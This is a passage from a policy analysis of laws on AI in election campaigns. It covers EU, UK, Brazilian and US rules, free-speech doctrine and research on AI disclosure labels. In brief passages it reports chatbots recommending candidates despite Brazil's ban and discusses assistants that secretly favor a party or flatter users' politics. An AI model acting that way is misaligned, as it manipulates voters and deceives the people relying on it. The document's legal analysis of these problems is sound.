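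A general-purpose assistant is usually outside the regulation, because no political actor is behind its answers and nobody pays for them. Yet the same definition covers a good deal of ordinary advocacy, including advertisements about legislation from environmental groups, civil society organizations and industry (Euronews, 2025). Eva Simon of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe objects in *We Need More Clarity on the Definition of Political Advertisement* that the vague language could cover advocacy campaigns and civic discussion.

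### Political ends in British law

Britain's ban on broadcast political advertising is even wider. The *Communications Act 2003* applies it to any advertisement that comes from a body whose objects are "wholly or mainly of a political nature", is "directed towards a political end", or is connected with an industrial dispute. Political ends include influencing elections, changing the law in any country, and influencing public opinion on "a matter of public controversy" in the United Kingdom.

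The first of these tests can exclude an advertiser regardless of what its advertisement contains. Animal Defenders International wanted to show a girl playing a primate in a cage and invite viewers to send £10 for an information pack. According to the High Court's 2006 judgment, published by The National Archives, the body that cleared television advertisements found this "acceptable in content" in April 2005 but refused it because the group's objects were mainly political. The body's practice was to accept advertising of this kind only from registered charities, whose objects the charity regulator had already checked.

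The second test covered a radio advertisement that asked for information about Christians' experiences at work. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2013 that the advertisement was political because the organization wanted the information for a public debate, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *When is an advert "political" for the purposes of a ban* (2013) explains. According to a summary of the case, *Regina (London Christian Radio Ltd and another) v Radio Advertising Clearance Centre* (2013), courts must judge an advertisement by its text and may consider the advertiser's motives only if the text states or implies them.

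That approach would be useful for AI because nobody would have to prove what a company intended when it trained a model. But a court would have to review a campaign chatbot's 40,000 transcripts instead of the script of one advertisement. The phrase "public controversy" would also suit an assistant poorly. Any answer that might influence opinion on nuclear power, immigration or the minimum wage would count as political, so a ban that used the phrase would stop an assistant from discussing much of the news.

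### The company that offers the AI

Brazil's 2026 rule applies even if nobody pays for the message and the speaker is not a political actor. The Superior Electoral Court's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) bars internet companies "that offer artificial intelligence systems" from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritizing candidates or parties, "even if the user asks". The companies also may not express opinions, indicate an electoral preference or favor anyone "directly or indirectly", including through automated answers.

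Of the four kinds of trigger, only this one clearly covers an assistant's ordinary answer to a voter. Whether it covers campaign chatbots is less clear. The court's 2024 rules let campaigns use labeled chatbots to talk with voters, and a campaign chatbot that could not favor its own candidate would be pointless. The ban presumably does not cover these chatbots, but a firm that builds them is also a provider of AI systems, and the wording does not exempt it. The court's separate rules for campaign advertising cover AI-made advertisements and apply to whoever is responsible for them. Open-weight models are a gap here too, because a person who runs one at home is not using a company's service.

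The part of the ban that covers recommending candidates was clear enough for companies to act on. Mendes (2026), in *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA*, reports that eleven platforms sent the court compliance plans, including ways to avoid voting recommendations. But a study by the campaign group Eko, described by Lopes (2026) in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*, found chatbots still suggesting candidates in August. The electoral prosecutor then opened an inquiry into AI companies suspected of breaking the rules, according to Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE*.

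The word "indirectly" is much harder to apply. Researchers at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, found that assistants avoided recommending anyone for president, but named Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva first in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both him and Flávio Bolsonaro. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, notes that this is not a sign of political preference. Alphabetical order cannot explain it, but Lula's position as sitting president might. A strict reader could still call it prioritizing a candidate, and a company cannot know in advance whether the court will agree. A list of forbidden acts, perhaps with a required order for candidates' names, would be easier to follow and enforce than a ban on indirect favor.

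### Systems built to influence votes

The EU's AI Act, a general law separate from the advertising regulation, classifies a system as high-risk if its intended use is "influencing the outcome of an election or referendum", or the way people vote, as quoted in the European Partnership for Democracy's analysis *Intentionality Unlocked*. Tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organizing a campaign, are exempt. High-risk systems remain legal, but their makers have to meet safety and accuracy requirements.

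Those requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the new start date for this category as December 2, 2027, replacing August 2, 2026. The requirements will therefore not apply to France's presidential election in the spring of 2027.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category in May 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out, but the guidelines show how the Commission reads the law. Its examples of high-risk systems include a chatbot that political actors use to persuade voters, a system for targeting political advertisements, and a tool that matches voters with the closest party. A tool that drafts slogans for a party to review and a neutral chatbot that tells people where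 to vote are both outside the category. So the Act covers the campaign chatbot but not the software that produces AI-made advertisements. EPD adds that it makes no difference whether a party, an agency or an advocacy group runs the chatbot, which closes the in-house gap in the advertising regulation.

On EPD's reading of the draft, a general-purpose assistant may count as a voter advice tool if it has no safeguards against giving voting advice, but not if it tells users it cannot give such advice. EPD welcomes this but complains that the point is buried in the text. It wants the final version, due by the end of 2026, to explain which safeguards are enough.

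Intention is the weak part of this trigger. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider defines the intended use, and no company that secretly favors a party will document that. The safeguards test helps a little, because a regulator can check for safeguards by asking the assistant how to vote.

### Four hard cases

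Some AI persuasion lacks an obvious sponsor or an obvious speaker. The American and British broadcast rules cover none of the four cases below, because no case involves a station. The answers for the other laws are interpretations of their wording that no court has tested on these facts.

| Hard case | EU advertising regulation | Brazil's provider rule | EU AI Act's high-risk category |
|---|---|---|---|
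| An assistant's unpaid answer to a voter's question | No | Yes, if it recommends or favors a candidate | Only if the assistant lacks safeguards against giving voting advice |
| A volunteer's bot that argues for a candidate | Usually not, unless the volunteer acts for the campaign | Probably not, since the volunteer does not offer AI to the public | Yes, if its purpose is to persuade voters |
| An assistant whose maker has tuned its politics | Possibly, but only the targeting rules would apply | Yes, if its answers favor a candidate | Yes, if a regulator can show the intention or finds no safeguards |
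| An AI agent that sends messages from a private account | Probably not | Unclear | Only if the agent's intended purpose includes influencing votes |

The volunteer's bot benefits from protections that lawmakers wrote for people. The EU regulation excludes political opinions "expressed in a personal capacity". Its preamble suggests considering whether the person is generally active in campaigning and whether the message goes to an indefinite number of people, so a bot that argues with strangers all day might lose the exemption. Even then, the labeling duties would not apply if nobody had paid the volunteer, because there would be no advertising service. Brazil's resolution protects the online speech of identifiable voters. It lets courts remove an automated profile only if the profile repeatedly commits electoral crimes or spreads falsehoods that could damage the electoral process.

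Under the EU definition, a company that tunes its assistant to favor a party might be producing political advertising in-house. The company could argue that the answers are editorial content, which the regulation exempts when it is "subject to editorial responsibility". To use this exemption, it would have to accept responsibility for the answers much as a newspaper does for its articles, and AI companies may prefer not to.

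Current law is least prepared for the agent. Brazil exempts messages that a "natural person" sends by consent, in private or in restricted groups, and the EU regulation's preamble exempts electronic messages when no advertising service is involved. Both exemptions are reasonable as long as people write their own messages, because few have the time to write to everyone they know. If 500 supporters in the invented district each let an agent write to 200 contacts, the agents would send 100,000 personal messages, each appearing to come from a friend. That is more than twice the number of conversations the campaign chatbot holds.

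If the campaign supplied the agent, the AI Act could address this without regulating the supporters. The Commission's draft treats linked AI components, including agents, as one system when together they serve a high-risk purpose, so the duties would fall on whoever built the tool. A drafter could also cap the number of automated messages that the private-message exemption covers. The cap would have to apply to the total sent from all accounts using the same campaign's tool, because no supporter in this example would reach an individual cap modeled on the FEC's figure of 500 calls in 30 days.

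## What free speech law allows

A cap on automated messages limits political speech, so a campaign that reached the cap would probably challenge it in court. American judges would first classify the rule, and the category they chose would largely decide the case. Judges in Europe, Canada and Australia would ask whether the cap restricts speech more than its purpose justifies, and they accept some purposes that American judges reject.

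### The American tests

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech" and binds only the government. OpenAI may stop ChatGPT from discussing candidates, but a state that ordered the company to do so would have to defend the order in court.

Courts apply their hardest test, strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech because of its subject or message, as most rules for election messages do. The government has to prove that such a law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work, and few laws pass.

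Accuracy rules would have trouble passing this test, even though the experiments on chatbots support them better than most other measures. The First Amendment generally protects false political claims. In 2016, a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false statements about candidates, partly because it covered even trivial falsehoods. A rule limited to voting procedures would be safer, since the Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that it did not doubt states' power to ban messages intended to mislead people about how to vote. That power covers a campaign that programs its chatbot to give the wrong election date, but it may not cover an assistant that gets the date wrong by mistake.

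Courts are even more hostile to viewpoint discrimination, or treating speech differently based on the side it takes. A ban on assistants that criticize the president would almost certainly fail for this reason. A ban on recommending any candidate treats all sides alike, so a court would probably treat it as a subject restriction and apply ordinary strict scrutiny.

Laws that apply whatever the speaker says face an easier test, intermediate scrutiny. As the U.S. Supreme Court described the test in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a law must serve a "substantial governmental interest" unrelated to suppressing expression. In 2020, the Court ruled on a challenge by political consultants to the federal ban on robocalls to cell phones. It struck out an exemption for collectors of government debt, because the exemption favored one subject over others, but left the ban in place for everyone, including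 campaigns. A limit on automated texts would therefore be safest if it covered advertisers and charities as well as campaigns.

Courts review campaign disclosure rules under exacting scrutiny, which is lighter than strict scrutiny because speakers can still speak when they have to disclose something. The government must show that the disclosure is substantially related to a sufficiently important interest, such as informing voters about who is paying. Since 2021, the Supreme Court has also required disclosure rules to be narrowly tailored, though they need not be the least restrictive option.

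When a law requires a company to state facts about its own services, judges often ask only whether the requirement unduly burdens speech. Even that test can be hard to apply to a large online service. Florida and Texas had required platforms to explain their decisions to remove posts. One appeals court thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would be too burdensome, while another thought that the platforms could simply expand their existing complaint systems. The same dispute would arise over a duty to explain each political answer an AI assistant gives, but much less over a duty to publish a monthly summary.

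### Why Congress could make stations share airtime

Equal time rules require a station to carry speech it didn't choose, which would normally be unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that objection from broadcasters in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania radio station had broadcast an attack on the journalist Fred Cook, and the FCC ordered it to give Cook time to reply. The justices upheld the order without dissent. They reasoned that if 100 people want licenses and there are only 10 frequencies, the government has to turn most of them away, so it can require those it licenses to share. They held that the rights of viewers and listeners were "paramount" over those of broadcasters and that equal time rested on the same principle.

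Newspapers won the opposite ruling five years later. Florida law gave candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that attacked them, and Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the state legislature, tried to use it against the Miami Herald. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck the law down because choosing what to print is an editor's job. The justices had some sympathy with the complaint that a few owners controlled the press, but they thought government control of content was worse.

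In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), a challenge to a law against indecent material online, the Supreme Court gave the internet the same protection as newspapers. The government relied on its greater powers over broadcasting, but the Court replied that those powers came from a long history of regulation, the shortage of frequencies when regulation began, and the way broadcasts enter the home uninvited. It found that none of this was true of the internet, where space was practically unlimited and people seldom came across material by accident. An AI assistant that answers only when a voter asks it something is even less intrusive than the websites of 1997.

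*Moody* extended *Tornillo*'s protection to social media. Texas had barred large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had passed a similar law. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that selecting and ordering other people's posts is expression, and that Texas could not seek a better balance of views by overriding a platform's choices. National Review reports that three justices dismissed much of this as "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks that were not needed to decide the case. Lower courts will still find the reasoning hard to ignore, because five justices joined it in full.

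The majority suggested that transmitting direct messages may involve less editorial choice than curating a feed. Phone networks carry a campaign chatbot's texts without editing them. A law requiring phone companies to carry every campaign's texts on equal terms would therefore have a much better chance of being upheld than one requiring an assistant to treat every candidate equally.

### Could scarcity justify duties on assistants?

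If a few AI assistants end up answering most voters' questions, Congress might want to impose duties like those in *Red Lion* on their providers. Supporters of such a law could cite the U.S. Supreme Court's observation in that decision that established stations had advantages over newcomers, such as the habits of their audience, even where a frequency was free. They could also cite a footnote in which the Court left open whether economic scarcity could justify access duties once frequencies were no longer scarce. Training a leading AI model costs far more than building a radio station. And an assistant often gives one answer where a search engine gives a page of links, so a candidate it leaves out is much like one whom every station refuses to put on the air.

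Supporters could also cite a precedent from cable television. In the 1990s, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to make cable operators carry local stations, although it accepted that operators exercise editorial discretion. An operator controlled the wire into the home and could cut off a station that depended on it. They would argue that an AI assistant has similar control over what its users learn about an election.

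The first argument against them is that the government created the scarcity in *Red Lion*. It had handed out the frequencies and barred everyone else from using them, and the justices said the stations' advantages came from "a preferred position conferred by the Government". Nobody needs a license to train a model, and a voter who distrusts one assistant can put the same question to another within a minute or run an open-weight model on a laptop. Second, the cable rules applied regardless of what the local stations broadcast, while a regulator enforcing equal treatment of candidates would have to judge the content of answers. Finally, the justices in *Tornillo* heard nearly the same argument about concentrated ownership and, as the majority in *Moody* recalled, spent six pages on it but still ruled for the newspaper.

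Under current law the opponents are probably right. Facebook and YouTube each had more than two billion users, but their size was not enough to justify the Texas law. Florida and Texas also wanted courts to treat platforms as common carriers, like phone companies, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court sends major internet case back to the lower courts*. That argument would be even weaker for AI assistants, which compose their own answers. Congress has a better chance if it regulates the market rather than the answers, since the majority in *Moody* named competition law as a legitimate way to protect access to information.

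### Whose speech is an assistant's answer?

There is little doubt that rules on AI-made advertisements and campaign chatbots restrict a campaign's speech, because the campaign uses the software to make its own case, as it might use a camera or a hired writer. It is less clear whose speech a rule on general-purpose assistants would restrict, since nobody chose the assistant's words and the company that runs it may not agree with them.

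The first court to consider the problem left it open. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers companion chatbots, over her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the company argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech. Garcia replied that output is not speech unless it reflects a human intention to communicate. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Garcia relied on a decision about Blackie, a talking cat, in which the judges noted that a cat is not a person and has no free speech rights. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway found that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, as Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) reports. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind these chatbots.)

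Conway was ruling on an early motion and did not resolve the issue. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed the ruling. *The Listener's First Amendment* contrasts the ruling with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law to ChatGPT's output, as if a publisher had written it. In another case, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and is now asking a federal court to reject OpenAI's free speech defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

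Companies that make AI assistants would prefer the assistants' answers to count as the companies' own expression. Barthold (2026) supports them in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that a company makes expressive choices when it selects training data and sets a model's guardrails. Justice Amy Coney Barrett was less sure about automated decisions, and asked in a separate opinion in *Moody* whether a person has made an expressive choice if a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

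A California ruling of August 5, 2026 shows how a court might decide which platform choices count as expression. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that Judge Edward Davila refused to suspend a state law restricting personalized feeds for children, which Meta, TikTok and YouTube had challenged. Davila called such a feed "merely a mirror" of the user's interests. He accepted that removing posts about self-harm expresses a value judgment, but not that predicting what someone will watch does.

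By that reasoning, a provider's policy against recommending candidates would be expression, because people at the company chose it on principle. If an assistant praises whichever party the user supports because its training rewarded agreeable answers, that praise looks less like expression and more like a reflection of the user's views. A state could then restrict political flattery more easily than dictate what a fair answer contains. But this was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge in a case about children. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that the majority in *Moody* had expressly set the question aside and that Judge Davila was wrong to treat recommendations as unprotected.

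### The rights of listeners

A rule can violate the First Amendment even if an assistant's answer is nobody's speech, because people also have a right to receive information. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist mail only to Americans who asked for it. The foreign governments that sent the mail had no First Amendment rights, but the Americans it was addressed to did. Barthold made the same point at a panel organized by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), saying that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he has no rights under the American Constitution. Barthold now works for NetChoice, the technology trade group that brought the *Moody* case.

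Conway accepted part of this argument. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the judge let Character.AI assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' output but declined to decide whether that output was speech. The digital rights group EFF warns that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticize it. This is the best argument for protecting assistants' answers, and it doesn't require treating the software as a speaker.

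It is less clear how far listeners' rights protect providers from rules on accuracy. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) describes two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. An appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, because publishers who feared lawsuits would avoid useful subjects. Tone, who works for the free speech group FIRE, thinks courts should treat general information from chatbots the same way. On that view, a voter who missed an election because of an assistant's error could not sue. But Conway allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed. Listeners also have an interest in information being accurate as well as plentiful, and *Red Lion* used listeners' rights to justify regulation.

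Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position on the panel, arguing that some of the choices developers make are expressive but many are not. If courts agree, drafters will have to specify which choices they are regulating. A rule that requires a provider to keep records of political answers interferes with expression much less than a rule about what those answers contain.

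### Proportionality in Europe, Canada and Australia

Elsewhere, it matters less whose speech an AI answer is. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and 45 other countries, protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas". Canada's Supreme Court also treats freedom of expression as protecting listeners. Australia has no general constitutional right to free speech, but its High Court inferred a freedom of political communication from the requirement that the people choose their members of Parliament directly, since voters need information to choose. This implied freedom limits legislatures and is not an individual right, so an Australian court could review a ban on AI answers about politics without deciding whether anybody had spoken.

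Under the Convention, a restriction must have a clear basis in law and pursue one of the aims listed in Article 10, such as protecting the rights of others. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society", meaning it meets a pressing social need and goes no further than that need justifies. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments some latitude, called the margin of appreciation, because they know local conditions better than it does. It has also accepted that states may need restrictions around elections that would be unacceptable at other times, since the Convention also guarantees free elections.

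Canadian courts judge limits on free speech with a test from *R. v. Oakes* (1986). The government must show that its objective is pressing and substantial, that the law is rationally connected to it, that the law impairs the right as little as reasonably possible, and that the benefits outweigh the harm. In *Harper* (2004), a case on spending limits, the Supreme Court of Canada did not require scientific proof and accepted a "reasoned apprehension" of harm where research could not settle the matter. This would help a government defending a rule on AI persuasion, since the evidence on whether such persuasion changes votes is uncertain.

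Australian judges ask whether a law burdens political communication and, if so, whether its purpose is compatible with representative government. Most of them then test whether the law is suitable, necessary and adequate in its balance. A law is not necessary if an obvious alternative would work as well and burden communication less. This approach resembles the Canadian test, but Australian results can differ sharply from European ones. Australia's High Court struck down a ban on broadcast political advertising in 1992, while the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's in 2013 by nine votes to eight.

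### The same cap in four legal systems

A legislature might limit each campaign in the invented district to 10,000 chatbot conversations in the last month before the vote, so that the richer side cannot dominate. The campaign that planned 40,000 conversations would then have 30,000 fewer. Under the earlier assumptions about persuasion, it would win between 150 and 2,160 fewer votes.

An American court would probably never consider those numbers, because in *Buckley v. Valeo* the Supreme Court called restricting some speakers in order to raise the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". The other courts would accept fairness as a purpose and examine the evidence.

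| Legal system | Is fairness between campaigns a legitimate aim? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | The cap fails, though a limit on all automated messages, meant to prevent nuisance, might pass |
| European Convention | Yes | The cap passes if the legislature studied the problem and campaigns have other good ways to reach voters |
| Canada | Yes | The cap passes if the government can explain why a looser limit would not work |
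| Australia | Yes | Uncertain, because the court may find that disclosure or a higher limit would do |

A legislature outside the United States should therefore record its evidence and the alternatives it rejected before it passes the cap. In the United States, a legislature should pay more attention to the cap's stated purpose than to its level. But a legislature cannot simply relabel a fairness rule as a nuisance rule, because a court would notice if the cap applied only to campaigns.

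### Libertarian and egalitarian views of election speech

These results reflect a disagreement about what elections need from the law. Libertarians point out that the people who write election rules are usually candidates themselves, and they do not trust officials to decide which arguments are misleading or which side has said enough. They see voters as adults who can hear a bad argument and reject it, and they think the remedy for false speech is to answer it. The majority in *Moody* shared this distrust of officials when it rejected "the government itself deciding when speech was imbalanced", however imperfect the private market might be.

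Reason's *What the Past Can Teach Us About Our AI Fears*, written during the 2024 campaign, applies this view to AI. It compares the alarm about AI with calls in the 1910s to ban faked photographs, and points out that people quickly exposed a robocall that imitated President Joe Biden. It warns that vague rules could outlaw parody or discourage AI services from giving voters facts about candidates' positions. A libertarian could add that cheap chatbots help poor campaigns, which could never afford much television advertising.

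Egalitarians begin with political equality. They think it makes little sense to guarantee each citizen one vote while letting wealth determine which arguments citizens hear before voting. The philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn compared democracy to a town meeting, where a moderator limits how long each person speaks so that everybody learns what they need to know. Egalitarians think the moderator's rules make free discussion possible. They also see private owners as a threat to speech, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Red Lion* when it refused to let station owners sell time "only to the highest bidders".

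If AI makes persuasion cheap, egalitarians have less reason to worry about campaign budgets and more reason to worry about who controls the assistants voters consult. Their argument is strongest against a provider that secretly favors a candidate, because voters cannot discount a bias they do not know about and rivals cannot answer it. Libertarians reply that a regulator with power over every assistant's political answers could do more damage than one biased company, whose users can leave. The eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion gives that reply some support, since the biased assistant barely changed opinions and its users rated it slightly worse.

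Egalitarians and libertarians would also disagree about how the law should treat a fair assistant. In *Red Lion*, the justices quoted John Stuart Mill's view that people should hear arguments "from persons who actually believe them". An egalitarian could conclude that even a balanced AI summary of a candidate's platform is a poor substitute for hearing from the candidate, and ask the law to make assistants link to the candidate's own words. A libertarian would see that requirement as a version of the right of reply that the Miami Herald refused to grant Pat Tornillo.

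## Disclosure of who paid, what was said and whether AI said it

Disclosure rules interfere with speech less than a right of reply does, because speakers keep control of their argument and only have to add facts about it. Broadcast law required stations to name the sponsor of a message and to keep a political file. Lawmakers have since added a notice that AI made the message or is holding the conversation. Most of the recent legislation and lawsuits concern the AI notice, but it probably does the least to protect voters from a persuasive chatbot.

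### Who paid

American stations have had to identify the sponsors of paid broadcasts since 1927. When a candidate advertises on television, the sponsor's name must stay on the screen for at least four seconds, in letters at least 4% as high as the picture.

In 2002 Congress passed the "stand by your ad" requirement, under which candidates for federal office must say in their ads that they approve the message and, on television, must also show their face. Outside groups must say that they are responsible for the content. A candidate who attacks a rival without the statement loses the right to the station's lowest rate for airtime. Supporters hoped that candidates would be embarrassed to put their names to vicious attacks. Attack advertising grew anyway, though viewers could tell whose it was. The requirement also depends on nobody else being able to produce the candidate's voice, and a forger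 with a voice-cloning tool can now add a convincing "I approve this message" to a fake ad.

Britain extended sponsor identification to the internet in November 2023. Its digital imprint gives the name and address of the promoter (the person responsible for publishing the material) and of anyone the promoter is acting for. Paid political advertisements need an imprint whoever runs them, and so do unpaid campaign posts by parties, candidates and registered campaigners. If the message has no room for the imprint, the promoter may put it somewhere readers can reach directly, such as a linked page.

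A campaign chatbot could easily meet a similar rule by naming the sponsor in its first text and again whenever a voter asked who was writing. But voters may not learn much from a name. Wisconsin voters who got texts from "Defend Our Courts" could not tell from the name who funded the group. The EU's advertising regulation addresses this by requiring the label to name both the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls it.

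### The public record

The American political file shows who bought airtime and at what price, but stations do not have to include a copy of the advertisement. That mattered little when anyone with a television could see the message. Online, advertisers can show a message only to people they choose, so Meta and Google began publishing searchable libraries of political advertisements in 2018. Meta's library shows each advertisement and its sponsor, with ranges for the amount spent and the number of views. It also breaks down the audience by age, sex and location, and keeps these records for seven years.

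The companies created these libraries voluntarily, and the EU then made the practice mandatory. Under Regulation 2024/900, a political advertisement must carry a label that links to a longer notice. The notice gives the amount paid, the source of the money, the election concerned and whether the sponsor used targeting. Publishers must keep the notices for seven years, and online advertisements must also go into a public European repository.

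Google and Meta instead stopped selling political advertisements in the EU, although the regulation was largely meant to expose the advertisements they sold. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025, and both had stopped by the time the regulation applied in full that October. Both complained of legal uncertainty, and Meta called the requirements "unworkable". They objected to the regulation's limits on targeting, its broad definition of political advertising and the paperwork for each advertisement.

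This made European campaigns less transparent in some ways. Undeclared political advertisements still appeared when the platforms' checks missed them. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to list every advertisement they carry, political or not, but they can delete an entry one year after the advertisement last ran, and the entry does not have to show what the advertisement cost. Researchers reported in September 2025 that Google had removed the political section for EU countries from its advertisement library, which made years of old campaign advertisements much harder to find. Campaigns meanwhile put more effort into ordinary posts and paid influencers, which leave the platform with no record of payment.

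The companies had done this before on a smaller scale. Google stopped taking political advertisements in Canada before the 2019 election because a new law required platforms to keep a public registry of them. It had also withdrawn from state races in Maryland and Washington after both states imposed record-keeping duties. Washington's duties, which cover purchasers, costs, targeting and distribution, are still among the most demanding, according to *The AI Election Ad Surge* (2026) by Divya Sridhar of BBB National Programs, an industry self-regulation group. In 2019 a federal appeals court sided with newspapers that challenged Maryland's law, pointing out that political advertising earns most websites little, so they will drop it if it brings legal risk.

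American television stations cannot respond this way to federal candidates, because their licenses oblige them to sell the candidates reasonable amounts of time. AI providers have no such obligation. If a law made OpenAI or Anthropic keep public records of every campaign that used its models, the company might forbid campaigns to use them, and the campaigns would switch to open-weight models. The duty to keep records should therefore fall on campaigns and on vendors such as Convos, which cannot withdraw from politics because it is their business.

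### Whether AI said it

The United States came closest to a federal AI notice in July 2024, when the FCC voted three to two, along party lines, to propose one for broadcasting. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the proposal would have required stations to ask every political advertiser whether an advertisement contained AI-generated content. If it did, the station would have had to announce on air that the message "contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence" and put the same statement in its political file.

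Pillsbury objected that the proposal covered any use of AI, even to adjust a video's contrast, and did not cover social media. Viewers used to seeing the notice on television might conclude that an online advertisement without one contained no AI. Stations would also have had trouble finding five spare seconds in a fixed-length commercial break.

The more serious objection was that the FCC had no power to make the rule. The free speech group FIRE (2024) examined the statutes the FCC relied on. The FCC's general power to act in the public interest was not enough, because a federal appeals court had already refused to let it regulate program content on that basis. The sponsorship statute concerns who paid for a broadcast and does not mention how it was made. The equal time statute forbids stations to censor candidates' advertisements, and FIRE argued that a station required to attach a notice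 casting doubt on an advertisement is interfering with it. The FCC replied that neutral disclaimers were allowed, but the decision it cited had required stations to put the same disclaimer on all candidates' advertisements or on none. The statute also imposes duties only for candidates' advertisements, so it gave the FCC little basis for covering those of outside groups.

The last point seems the hardest to answer, and the FCC partly conceded it when proposing the rule. The FCC never adopted the rule, and Brendan Carr, one of the two commissioners who had voted against it, became chairman in January 2025. The FEC's chairman had insisted that only the FEC could regulate such notices. But Sridhar notes that the FEC also declined to write an AI rule in 2024, saying its existing rules against fraudulent misrepresentation apply to any technology. A federal AI notice would therefore probably need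 a new act of Congress.

California has had a bot disclosure law since July 2019. It forbids using a bot to communicate with people online while hiding that it is a bot, if the aim is to deceive them about the content in order to sell something or influence a vote. Clearly stating that the account is a bot is enough to comply. But a prosecutor has to prove intent to deceive. The definition of "online" also covers websites and apps, so the law may miss the ordinary text messages that campaign chatbots mostly use.

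Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2026 and requires disclosure regardless of intent. A company that provides a chatbot must design it to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. For satire and other creative work, the disclosure may take a form that does not spoil the work.

Brazil's labeling rule, Article 9-B of the TSE's resolution on campaign advertising, is the most specific. A campaign that uses synthetic content must say prominently that the material is fabricated or manipulated and name the technology. The notice goes at the start of an audio message and on every printed page that contains the content. Logos, routine improvements to picture or sound quality, and the usual composite photographs of candidates with their allies are exempt, so the rule avoids the excess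 that Pillsbury saw in the FCC's proposal. Campaign chatbots must also carry the notice, and they may not impersonate the candidate or any other real person. The ban on impersonation is worth copying, because a voter who knows that software is writing could still believe that the candidate had approved each reply.

### What labels do to voters

An AI label does little to weaken a written argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages raised support by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though 94.6% of the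 participants who saw a label believed it. The chatbot experiments on the American, Canadian and Polish elections suggest the same, because their participants knew they were talking with AI and still changed their minds.

Labels work somewhat better on fabricated pictures, where the question is whether something happened. Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), an article by the AI policy scholar Stefani Langehennig, describes two experiments from 2025 in which 7,579 Americans saw misleading AI-generated images. People who saw warning labels were less likely to believe the posts' claims. But labels that said only that AI had made the image hardly changed people's willingness to share or respond to it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and many who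 accepted the warning that it was fake still relied on the confession when judging guilt.

Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested news headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled "AI-generated," whether the headlines were true or false, and even if a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling headlines false.

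Disclosing the use of AI can hurt the advertiser. In 2024, researchers at New York University tested the wording required in Florida and Michigan on advertisements for fictional candidates. The labels made people think less of the candidate who ran an attack advertisement, without changing their opinion of its target. Kuckuk (2025), in slides for Vermont legislators that cite the study, concludes that the effects of labels are small, depend on the wording and may hurt the campaign that uses them. A campaign therefore has a reason to omit the label if it expects no penalty. By early September 2026, according to Langehennig's article, the Wesleyan Media Project had found at least 164 political advertisements made or improved with AI in the midterm campaign, backed by nearly $80 million. About seven in ten had no AI disclosure, though many of these may have been harmless or legal without one.

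Voters outside an experiment probably notice labels less often, because nobody is paying them to look at the screen. Legislators have tried to solve this by specifying the labels' size and duration, but some of the required labels leave little room for the message. Montana, for example, requires a spoken disclosure to last at least eight seconds, which is longer than a six-second online advertisement.

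### State deepfake laws in court

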